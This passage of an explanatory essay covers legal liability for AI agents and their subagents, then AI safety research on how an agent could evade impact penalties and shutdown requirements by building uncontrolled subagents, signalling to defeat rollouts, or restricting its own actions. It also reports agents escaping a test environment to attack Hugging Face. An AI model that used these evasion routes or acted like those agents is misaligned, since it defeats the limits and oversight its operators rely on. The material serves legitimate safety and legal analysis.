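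The instances would probably fail the condition on separately developed systems, because one developer trained the weights that both use. The companies could reply that a trading system also includes instructions, data and tools, and that two firms using the same spreadsheet software do not share a trading system. This reply is good if the model only summarises the news, but weak if it chooses the trades. The companies could solve the problem by using models from different developers, but then the instances would no longer be copies.

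Even if the instances passed all five conditions, the rule on identical strategies could still apply. With the same instructions and data, they might trade almost identically, and the parent would then probably have to count 30 percent of the grain trader's position. If the companies gave the two instances different instructions, they could follow different strategies, and the rule would not apply.

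The cash rule would be much easier to apply to two instances making deposits for the same customer. If the bank knew the money was that customer's, it would have to add up the deposits, no matter how carefully the customer had kept the instances separate.

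## Who answers in law for what an AI agent's delegates do?

A bank that knows which customer a courier is depositing cash for must count the cash as that customer's. Agency law, the general law on acting for other people, applies the same idea to contracts, injuries and knowledge. It was developed for human helpers and already has rules for a helper who brings in another helper.

### Subagents and co-agents

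The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Agent and Principal* defines an agent as a person who performs services for a principal by agreement and is subject to the principal's control, or right to control, over how the person performs them.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, defines a subagent as someone whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An agent may appoint a subagent only if the principal has authorized it or outsiders could reasonably believe so.

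Suppose Ruth agrees to sell a painting for its owner and, with his permission, hires Tom, a dealer in another city. Tom sells the painting and keeps the money. The buyer owns the painting because Tom had authority to sell it. Ruth owes the owner the price even if she chose Tom carefully, and it is up to her to recover the money from Tom.

Co-agents aren't responsible for one another's acts just because they share a principal. A manager who hires a clerk for a company normally appoints a co-agent, because the clerk works for the company, not the manager. If the clerk steals, the company can't demand the money from the manager unless the manager also did something wrong. Ruth's case is different because she promised to do the job herself and passed part of it on.

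Principals can also appoint co-agents directly, for example in a power of attorney. The Maine Legislature's *Coagents and Successor Agents* lets each one act independently unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. If a father names his two daughters as co-agents and writes that "my agent may give away $10,000 a year", the family could argue about whether the limit is $10,000 or $20,000. The total is similarly unclear when the instruction for software agents is "each agent may spend $500".

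A lead AI agent that splits up a task is in much the same position as Ruth, but the legal categories do not fit it. In Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the rule on who can be an agent covers "any person", and a computer program is not a person. The Restatement treats a program as an instrument of its user, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Ruth's liability is also useful only because she can pay, and nobody can sue a lead agent. If its subagent wastes the company's money, the company bears the loss unless the software's supplier has to pay. The law professor Noam Kolt makes a wider version of this point, summarised in Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave*. He argues that incentives do not motivate an algorithm and that enforcement is difficult when nobody can punish the agent itself.

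Dickinson Wright thinks the instrument view is bad for companies, since none of them can use the defense that its agent acted on its own. But the view can also help them, because an employer generally has to pay for an employee's careless driving at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, while the owner of a tool generally pays only if someone was careless or the tool was defective. A company sued over a subagent's mistake may therefore want to call the subagent a tool and show that the company took reasonable care.

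### When no single employee knows enough

Many offences require the defendant to have known certain facts. Agency law usually treats a principal as knowing the relevant facts that its agents learn in their work, but sometimes each agent knows only some of them.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time by presenting several cheques, all below $10,000, to one teller at once. The bank filed no reports, but it was guilty only if it had wilfully broken the reporting law. The trial judge told the jury that if several employees each knew part of the reporting requirement and together knew all of it, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and that a company's knowledge is the sum of those parts. Without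 such a rule, a company could protect itself by making sure that no employee knew everything.

The main criticism of combining employees' knowledge is that it can create a guilty mind that nobody had. If one teller knows only the law and another knows only the customer, both are innocent, but adding their knowledge together turns a failure to share information, which is at worst careless, into knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about knowingly false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. took this objection seriously and refused to let the government prove knowledge by combining innocent facts held by different employees. Even in the Bank of New England case, combined knowledge was not enough to convict, because the jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, which it could infer from flagrant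 indifference to its duties.

Subagents, each with its own context, often work in this divided way. Say a company uses them to sell brake pads. One subagent reads test reports showing that a batch failed, a second writes a web page stating that every batch passed, and a third takes the orders. Under the First Circuit's reasoning, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew its page was false. Under the Washington court's, the prosecutor would probably have to find a person who knew, or who recklessly kept the facts apart.

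Both arguments work only if a subagent can know things on the company's behalf. If it is only a tool, the test report is more like an unread document in the company's files. Some rules already treat a company as knowing what such documents contain, including the casino regulation that treats a casino as knowing what is in its own books and logs. A rule of that kind would apply to the brake-pad company whether or not software can know things.

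Combining what each individual knows would be easier to justify for a company's subagents than for its employees. Employees forget things and go home, but a company can store everything its subagents read and have another agent compare the records. A company still has good reasons to keep some facts apart, such as protecting patients' records or limiting what a hacked subagent can reveal, so a court would do better to ask why the facts stayed apart than to combine them automatically.

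### How cases and statutes assign the act

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal decision, fits the instrument view. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death, and it replied that a passenger could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's site ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The case therefore does not show that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. Dickinson Wright nevertheless expects American courts to reach the same result.

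California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to Mondaq, this means a company cannot plead lack of control over its agent's decisions. The statute does not by itself make anyone liable, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another company was at fault.

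Contracts have separate rules. Dickinson Wright notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can commit its user to a deal that no human reviewed. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it.

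Suppose a company wants 40 chairs and each of its five subagents mistakenly orders 40. If the orders go to five suppliers, none has reason to suspect a mistake, and the company probably has to pay for all 200 chairs. If one supplier receives all five orders within a minute, the company can argue that the supplier should have noticed the mistake, because it could see the orders together.

### Liability for agents that hack

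In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them carried out the attack. No one had to work out which company answered for which agent, because OpenAI had built and was running them all.

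The company's state of mind is harder to establish. Dickinson Wright notes that American hacking laws generally punish knowing or intentional conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that was unaware of what its agents were doing. Combining pieces of knowledge would not solve this, because the agents had already pooled what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files, and prosecutors would still lack a person who knew. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the case. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

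On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block offenders. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company knew about a particular break-in.

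Accounts of the bill differ on whose recklessness matters. In that summary it is the agent's, but Hawley wrote in the Washington Post that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Courts could apply his version much more easily, because they are used to judging whether a person or company took an unreasonable risk and have no settled way to judge whether a program did.

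Delegation raises another problem with the phrase "knowingly run an AI agent". A company may know it runs a lead agent without knowing that this agent has started 20 others. If a court treats the whole delegation tree as one agent, knowingly running the lead agent is enough. If each member is a separate agent, prosecutors might have to prove that the company knew about the one that broke in, which would give companies a reason not to check what their agents have started.

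The bill had made little progress by November. Hawley's release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as "announced", although MeriTalk's headline says the senators introduced it. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not passed a federal AI law and would not sit again until after the November elections. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would follow if the bill passed. An earlier bill sponsored by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products so that victims could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

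### What the contracts provide

Contracts are moving responsibility in the other direction. Dickinson Wright reports that the commercial terms of one of the biggest AI providers now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The firm describes businesses as stuck between a law that would expand liability and fine print that shifts it onto them.

Such terms bind only the parties that accept them. Suppose a hotel runs a booking agent on the provider's model, and the agent damages a hospital's server. The hospital never accepted the provider's terms, so it can sue both the hotel and the provider. The terms affect which of those two finally bears the cost, but they cannot move criminal guilt from one company to another. The bill would therefore expand what the provider owes outsiders, while the terms reduce what the hotel can recover from the provider. A small customer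 could be liable as an operator and have no claim against the company whose model broke in.

A bill published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office includes a section on "unconscionable liability limitations". Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act covers agents that consumers authorise to deal with online platforms for them. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the June 2026 draft gives providers duties that a contract cannot waive. Warner introduced the bill in July, on the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

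### Subagents from different companies

Responsibility is harder to assign when the delegates come from several companies. Suppose a hotel asks company X's agent to settle a bill for 900,000 yen, about $6,000. X's agent passes the job to company Y's agent but leaves out the currency. Y's agent assumes dollars and uses company Z's payment tool to pay $900,000. Each company can point to another's mistake, and nobody at the hotel chose Y or Z.

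Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains why existing doctrines handle such cases badly. Product liability rules for companies that assemble products from other firms' parts assume that someone chose the parts in advance, but here X's agent chose them while it was working. Employers and other principals answer for people they authorised, but nobody authorised this combination. The three companies might share liability as joint wrongdoers, but a court can only divide the blame if it knows what passed between the agents, and most systems do not record that. She adds that the EU's AI Act, which assigns duties to companies that provide and deploy AI systems, has a similar gap when an agent picks another provider's tool on its own.

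Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. The words "developed, modified, or used" seem broad enough to take it from all of them. The statute's gap is instead that each company can still blame the other two.

She offers legislators several ways to divide the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect everything from any of the companies, as the US pension insurer can from any member of a controlled group. Proportional fault would be fairer but needs good records. Legislators could also presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent, X in this example, bears the main responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This option comes closest to the ordinary law of subagents, because X's agent took on the job and passed part of it along, as Ruth did.

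But Ruth agreed to sell the painting, and X may only have supplied software that the hotel set up to use outside agents. The presumption makes more sense against a company that sells a finished service, such as paying bills, than against one that sells a general-purpose program. Insurance could pay victims before anyone settles who is to blame. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a congressional event in October discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents. The panel also warned that liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model.

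### Tracing an act to a principal

These rules work only if someone can find out which agent acted and for whom. Srinivasan wants every handoff between agents to leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Software for much of this already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published a common format for recording agents' actions and tool calls across systems. But a record that names only "agent 4417" is little use if nobody knows whose agent that is.

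An agent identifier fills that gap by linking an agent to a developer, an operator or a user. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identification. NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 that treats identity as a priority. Senator Mark Warner's bill would go further. According to his office (2026), it would create a register of trusted agents at the FTC and require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation.

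The June draft would also bar a provider from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent, according to FindKnowDo. This is stricter than the Restatement, under which an agent's authority to appoint a subagent can be implied. How much stricter depends on how a regulator reads the draft. If one approval covers "specialist agents as needed", little changes. If a lead agent needs a fresh approval for each of 100 subagents, users will either stop using subagents or click "yes" without reading.

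A delegation token records who passed authority to whom, and one method uses digital signatures. Each party signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the party's public key. Suppose Mei signs a statement that agent A may book travel for her until Friday, and includes A's public key. A signs a second statement that passes the permission to agent B and includes B's public key. B then signs a booking and sends the airline all three documents. The airline checks the first signature with Mei's public key, and each later one with the key in the document before it. If someone has changed a statement or added an agent without permission, one of the checks fails.

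Other systems rely on a central server. Under a 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens, the server can issue a signed token that names Mei as the principal, B as the current agent and A as an earlier one. The standard requires the airline to consider only Mei and B when deciding whether to accept the booking. Earlier agents are listed only for information, so an investigator can find A's role in the token.

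The table sets out what the airline can learn from a chain of signatures that passes every check.

| Question | What the chain proves |
|---|---|
| Did Mei's key authorise A, and A's key authorise B? | It did, and nobody has altered the statements since. |
| Did Mei herself authorise A? | The chain proves this only if the key is really hers and nobody else has used it. |
| Did Mei want this booking? | It proves at most that her permission was wide enough to cover it. |
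| Why did B make the booking? | It proves nothing about this. B may have misread the task or obeyed instructions hidden in a web page. |
| Who pays if the booking is wrong? | It provides evidence, but the law and the contracts decide. |
| What other agents are working for Mei? | It proves nothing about this. |

The last row matters most for a shared limit, because a chain leads from one agent back to the principal and leaves out the other branches. The purchasing agent's delegation tree has 31 members, but a chain from one of the 25 agents at the bottom lists only three, so even a seller who checks it correctly learns nothing about the other 28. Counting the whole tree requires combining all the chains. Even then, if Mei has registered two keys under two names, the chains will lead to two principals.

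## Can an AI system escape a limit by creating a subagent?

A person might register two keys under two names to get two budgets. Similarly, an AI system might use a subagent to do what a limit prevents it from doing itself. AI safety researchers have studied this possibility for a family of limits called impact measures. In 2020, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a capable agent could get around several of these measures.

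### Penalising an agent for gaining power

An impact measure penalizes an AI system for changing the world, or its own power, too much. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that this is appealing because teaching a system to avoid large changes may be easier than teaching it everything people value.

Alex Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, looks at what the agent is able to achieve. The designer first picks a set of reward functions, which are rules for scoring how well an agent reaches some goal. The agent doesn't have these goals, and they serve only as yardsticks. When the agent takes action a in situation s, the penalty is

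PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|, added up over every yardstick R.

Q_R(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under R if it took action a and then pursued R as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Q_R(s, ∅) is the same total if the agent did nothing for the first step. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both add to the penalty. The agent tries to maximise the reward for its real goal minus some multiple of the penalty.

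Suppose there are two goals, and after doing nothing the agent could score 10 on the first and 4 on the second. If buying a server would change those scores to 13 and 3, the penalty for buying it is the total change, 3 + 1 = 4. An agent that suddenly becomes better at many unrelated goals has probably gained power, whatever it plans to do with that power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to complex environments.

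Q_R describes what this particular agent could achieve by its own best efforts. Such measures are "indexical", like the words "I" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who uses them. The air pressure in Dhaka is not indexical, because it is the same no matter who changed it.

### The robot and the two buttons

Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid. Its real goal is to get a robot onto a blue button, which earns a reward of 1. Its power is measured only by how much reward it could earn from a red button, which also gives 1 the first time any robot steps on it. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1, so a robot d turns from the red button could earn γ^d. The robot starts eight turns from the red button, so if γ is 0.9, it could earn 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

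In this example, the penalty counts only gains in ability relative to a world in which the robot never acted, a comparison called the inaction baseline. Nothing else on the grid moves, so the penalty is zero while the robot stays at least eight turns from the red button. If the robot were three turns away, it could earn 0.73, and the penalty would be based on the 0.30 difference from the baseline. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so if the penalty has enough weight, the robot takes a detour of 28 turns instead.

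It can do better by building a second robot from nearby parts. It leaves off the legs, writes the program, and makes the program hard to change. Then it attaches the legs. Throughout the construction, the builder's fastest way to reach the red button is still to walk there itself in eight turns, so its measured ability stays at 0.43.

The subagent then takes the short route and reaches the blue button in nine turns. It passes within one turn of the red button, where its own ability to earn the red reward is 0.9. But the formula covers only the builder, which is still eight turns away, so the penalty remains zero. This plan is faster than the detour if building the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns.

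The trick works only if the builder gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed orders, the builder could get a robot onto the red button in one turn by shouting "go south", and the builder's measured ability would rise sharply. A penalty meant to limit power can therefore give an agent a reason to create helpers that it cannot direct. The doctors who leased back their own nurses exploited a similar gap.

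Armstrong also gives a general version for the formula above, which compares each action with a single step of doing nothing (the stepwise inaction baseline). The agent programs its subagent to watch what the agent does next. If the agent starts to pursue one of the yardstick goals, the subagent dismantles itself. Otherwise, the subagent pursues the real goal. Q_R(s, a) describes what would happen if the agent pursued R, and in that case the subagent would be gone. Building it therefore leaves every Q_R unchanged, and the penalty is zero. From then on the agent does nothing, which is the same as the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

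This general version assumes that the agent can build the subagent in one action. Armstrong concedes that this assumption is the most open to criticism, since a real agent would have to avoid the penalty at every stage of construction. He argues that a superintelligent agent could do so in most situations. The agents in these arguments can also calculate the best possible plan and program a subagent exactly, so the examples show what the penalty would permit but are not evidence of how current AI systems behave.

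### Why losses are easier to limit than gains

Armstrong applied the argument to three impact measures. The table gives his results under the inaction baseline.

| Measure | What it penalises | Does a subagent neutralise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in a long list of facts about the world | No |
| Relative reachability | Losses in the agent's ability to bring about different states of the world | No |
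| Attainable utility | Gains and losses in the agent's ability to earn the yardstick rewards | Mostly |

Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed the first measure in 2017. Designers choose billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates what each would have been if it had never been switched on, and is penalized for any deviation. Creating a subagent doesn't avoid the penalty, because changes the subagent makes also count.

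Relative reachability, developed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much harder states have become for the agent to reach, averaged over all possible states. It is indexical, like attainable utility, but it counts only losses. Suppose the agent could score 10 on some goal before it built a subagent and can still score 10 afterwards. The two working together could score at least 10, since cooperation cannot make their best joint plan worse. A limit on the agent's losses therefore also limits the pair's losses. A limit on gains does not carry over, because the agent might be able to score only 10 alone while the pair could score 500.

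Attainable utility penalises both gains and losses of power, but a subagent undermines only the limit on gains. The opposite would be safer. Relative reachability is not very reassuring either, because, as Naiff and Goel point out, a powerful enough agent can do drastic things and still keep its ability to reach other states.

The limit still restrains the subagent somewhat. If the subagent in the grid world headed for the red button itself, the builder could earn the red reward just by waiting, so the builder's measured ability would rise. The subagent can therefore become able to press the button but must not press it. In the discussion of his post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong says that attainable utility roughly turns into twenty billion questions. This is probably a weak version, though, because nobody chose the rewards used to measure ability to cover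 every important change.

The post itself shows that even twenty billion questions fails with the plain stepwise baseline. That baseline resets at every step, so an agent that does nothing after building its subagent always matches it.

### Can the penalty apply to the act of creation?

Krakovna replied in the same discussion that nobody should use the stepwise baseline in that form, since it misses every delayed effect, with or without subagents. To catch these effects, designers add "inaction rollouts", which compare the world some steps after the action with the world after the same number of steps doing nothing. If a subagent earns one of the yardstick rewards during those steps, its creator is penalized for creating it.

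In her view, the grid-world subagent avoided this only because it never went to the red button, and because the yardstick in the version she was discussing rewarded only the agent itself for pressing the button. Designers could choose yardsticks that any subagent would trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

Armstrong answered that this requires identifying what a subagent is in general, a problem he called unsolved and suspected was unsolvable. Elsewhere he explains the difficulty with an example in which an agent rolls a boulder towards the blue button instead of sending a robot. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose to turn, but a subagent with a fixed program is no freer to turn.

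Krakovna responded that her yardstick only requires recognising the starting state, which involves no definition of a subagent. She seems right about that. Armstrong's second objection is more serious. The trick works whenever its penalty is lower than the penalty for doing the job directly, even if it is not zero. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with a penalty of 0.1 each, or 2 in total. If creating a subagent carries a penalty of 1 and there is no penalty afterwards, the agent will still create it. A yardstick that almost any lasting change would trigger also raises the penalty for ordinary work, so it may not alter that comparison. Krakovna accepted that the comparison matters and said she had only meant to show that creating a subagent does not escape the penalty.

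In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong argued that a subagent could also defeat more general rollouts, which assume for comparison that the agent follows a set policy for a while. The subagent would behave well only in that imagined case, like a car that runs clean only when it detects an emissions test. The agent could signal with a tiny action that the imagined case was not real. Krakovna found the proposal unclear and still thought that a subagent earning any yardstick reward would lead to a penalty.

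His later illustrated account partly supports her. When the rollout policy is to do nothing, the agent's real behaviour matches the imagined case. The subagent therefore cannot tell the two apart, and the weaker rule against pressing the red button still binds it.

### Turner's change of yardstick

Turner took a different approach and dropped the outside yardsticks. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to get better at its own goal, so the penalty should apply to exactly that:

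penalty = λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, ∅))

V is the most reward the agent could expect on its own goal from a given point, and Q(now, ∅) is what it could expect if it first did nothing for one step. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The numerator counts only gains in ability. The denominator is the expected reward the agent loses by wasting a step, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from fading as the agent grows more powerful.

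This removes much of the reason to build Armstrong's subagent, because to keep the penalty at zero, the subagent would have to stop its builder from getting better at the goal the subagent was meant to serve.

Armstrong then found a way around the new formula, using a problem that another participant, Ofer, had raised. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent is programmed to hold the agent back for one turn and then pursue the goal. If the agent finishes a turn late, the subagent pursues the goal at once. On every turn of the construction, the agent has the same prospects whether it works or pauses, so the formula shows no gain. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty.

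Turner thought this was a fault in how the formula measures inaction, and that a better design might fix it. He admitted that it had survived all his other improvements, which he took as some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder to fix.

He also largely agreed with Armstrong that the problem arises whenever an agent can restrict its own future actions. The robot in the grid world could jam its own steering so that it could not turn towards the red button, and then walk straight past it without creating a subagent. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the flaw to the same source. The penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its own possible policies, so changing which policies are possible changes the penalty.

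In 2023, Naiff and Goel still listed as open problems how an agent could bypass an impact measure and whether anyone could prove that it could not. They also observe that the subagent is only a symptom, because an agent could avoid the penalty just as well by persuading a human to act for it. A better definition of "subagent" would not prevent this.

### Subagents that accept correction

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, sets out what it would take for an AI system to let people correct it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates its five requirements. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, must not itself try to get the button pressed, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal. Any subagents or successors it builds must also respect shutdown commands.

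Without the requirement on subagents, an agent could start a copy that ignores shutdown orders and then obey such an order itself. Nayebi therefore makes the requirement recursive, so every subagent must meet the same conditions in all later rounds, including the requirement on its own subagents.

Checking this from outside is difficult. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computer program eventually stops, and no procedure can decide that for all programs. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but otherwise the proposal relies on how the agent is built. The agent has an explicit "spawn" action, and everything it starts that way inherits its values, much as a child agent can inherit part of a budget.

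*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a similar property, recursive corrigibility, for any agents that a goal gives a system reason to create. The definition assumes that the set of actions that create agents without this property has already been specified, so neither proposal avoids Armstrong's question of what counts as a subagent. A spawn command is easy to recognise as creating a subagent, but an agent could also email a program to a stranger who runs it.

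Koen Holtman's work suggests that some agents might prefer correctable subagents even without a rule requiring them. In the toy-universe simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent avoided successors whose reward functions differed materially from its own, but was indifferent to differences too small to affect its decisions. Holtman also expects, in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), that penalties for losing abilities will lead an agent to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect, if resources are limited and the future is uncertain. This fits Armstrong's result, since penalising losses favours helpers that the agent controls, while penalising gains favours helpers that it doesn't.

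Subagents can inherit correctability without sharing a limit. If every purchasing agent stops when the company tells it to, but each has its own allowance, total spending can still grow with every new subagent until the company tells them to stop.

### One agent's limit and a limit on the outcome

If the purchasing company's rule is "the lead agent must not be able to spend more than $500", creating a subagent that the lead agent cannot direct may not break it, because the lead agent may not be able to spend any more than before. In that case, the rule doesn't cover the subagent's purchases, and neither does a limit on the lead agent's own purchases. A limit on total spending covers purchases by any agent.

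Twenty billion questions suggests keeping purchases by staff and unrelated agents out of that total by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the system had never run. If $800 leaves the account in a day, and staff would have spent $300 of it anyway, the system is responsible for $500. That figure includes purchases by its subagents, by their subagents and by any outside service they hired, and nobody has to decide which of them counts as an agent.

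The $300 is only an estimate, however, and a system that makes the estimate itself has a reason to guess high. This resembles Naiff and Goel's warning that an agent may distort its own picture of the world to make its impact look small. The comparison can also reward harmful attempts to undo things. An agent that has gone over the limit could get back under it by cancelling an old order, even if other people now rely on the delivery.

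It also counts human decisions that the system influenced. If the agent persuades an office manager to buy a $400 desk, the purchase is part of the difference the agent made, even though the manager chose to buy it. Whether the $400 should come out of the agent's budget depends on whom the company means to count, which arithmetic cannot determine.

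## How can one budget be enforced across agents that run in parallel?

Once a company has decided whose purchases count towards its $500 budget, software has to keep the count while several agents buy things at the same time. In 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after one of its servers failed to keep a count of this kind.

### Knight Capital's missing count

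A broker often splits a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to several exchanges. Its software must count the shares that the child orders buy or sell and stop when the total reaches the size of the parent order. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the company's servers still contained a trading function that it had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted these shares to a different part of the program and did not retest the old function.

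In July 2012 Knight installed new software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, which kept sending child orders because it did not compare them with the parent order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the server. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

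While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit did not stop the trading because Knight had not linked the account to automatic controls on the company's overall exposure. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

An AI agent and its subagents need the same kind of addition, but they may form several levels and run on different computers.

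### One rule for every agent in the tree

A budget covers a whole delegation tree if every agent in it follows one rule: what the agent spends itself, plus the budgets it hands to its subagents, may not exceed the budget it received. If agent i has budget b_i and spends c_i directly, the rule is

c_i + Σ b_j ≤ b_i, added up over every subagent j that agent i starts itself.

Researchers call this a conservation law, because agents can pass budget to one another but cannot create more of it.

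The rule relates each agent only to its immediate subagents, but it limits spending across the whole tree. Let T_i be the total spent by agent i and all the agents below it. We can prove by induction, starting from the bottom of the tree, that T_i ≤ b_i for every agent.

An agent with no subagents spends only its own c_i, and the rule says that c_i ≤ b_i, so the claim holds for it. Now take an agent whose subagents all satisfy the claim, so that T_j ≤ b_j for each of them. Then

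T_i = c_i + Σ T_j ≤ c_i + Σ b_j ≤ b_i,

and the claim holds for this agent too. Repeating the step level by level reaches the lead agent, so the whole tree spends no more than the lead agent's budget. The proof doesn't depend on how many agents there are, so no agent gains anything by starting another.

The table applies the rule to the purchasing agent's tree of 31 agents, which could spend $15,500 under separate limits.

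| Agents | Budget each | Kept for own purchases | Passed to subagents | Most this level can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lead agent | $500 | $100 | 5 × $80 = $400 | $100 |
| 5 subagents | $80 | $30 | 5 × $10 = $50 | $150 |
| 25 agents below them | $10 | $10 | Nothing | $250 |
| Total | | | | $500 |

When a subagent and everything below it have finished, its parent can take back their unspent budget. If one of the five subagents and everything below it finish after spending $20 of their $80 budget, the lead agent recovers $60 and can give it to another subagent. The proof still holds, with the $20 they spent in place of the $80 budget.

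*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes conservation laws for AI agents. It opens with an engineering team whose four research agents had no spending limit. Two of them got stuck for eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the team received a $47,000 bill.

Ye and Tan's rule for delegation requires only that the subagents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's, and it leaves out what the parent itself spends. A lead agent with $500 could give five subagents $100 each and then spend another $500 itself, for a total of $1,000. Ye and Tan also require total spending to stay within the system's budget, and they suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent as a reserve. The reserve prevents this overspending if the software limits the parent to spending only that amount. Including the parent's own spending in the rule is simpler.

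In a test of the system on 50 research topics, three agents shared 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which AI providers usually measure and charge for use. The system never handed out more than the total. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. The reported zero violations therefore refer to how the system divided the budget, not to how much each agent used.

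The overspending happened because the software checks an agent between actions and receives the cost of a model call only after the call ends. This breaks the first step of the proof above, that an agent with no subagents spends no more than its budget. The conservation law therefore depends on how well each individual payment is checked.

### Keeping the count when agents act at once

Suppose $100 is left and two agents each want to buy something for $80. If both check the balance before either buys, both see enough money and go ahead, and together they overspend by $60. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the order of the steps.

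A locked counter keeps parallel agents from overspending a shared budget. Each agent reads the balance, checks that it covers the purchase and subtracts the price in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. If one agent's purchase leaves $20, the next agent has to stop if its purchase costs more than that. Any agent can use whatever money remains, but every agent needs a connection to the counter.

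Escrow sets aside part of the budget for each agent in advance. Each agent checks only its own part, so it needs no contact with the others. As with a tax allowance split equally within a group of companies, part of the budget can go unused. If the two agents have $50 each, neither can make an $80 purchase, even though the company's total budget would cover it. Moving money between the agents fixes this, but the transfer must not leave the same $50 in both agents' shares.

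A programming language can also prevent a program from giving the same budget to two agents. In most languages, a program can copy the number 100 into two variables and give one to each agent, and both will look like valid balances. Rust lets programmers define values that have only one owner at a time. If a program gives such a budget to one agent and then tries to use it again, Rust's compiler rejects the code before it can run. The owner can split a $100 budget into two of $50, which destroys the original. An agent may leave its budget unused, but that can only lead to underspending.

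This protection applies only within a single program, so Rust doesn't stop a second program on another computer from starting with its own record of the same $100.

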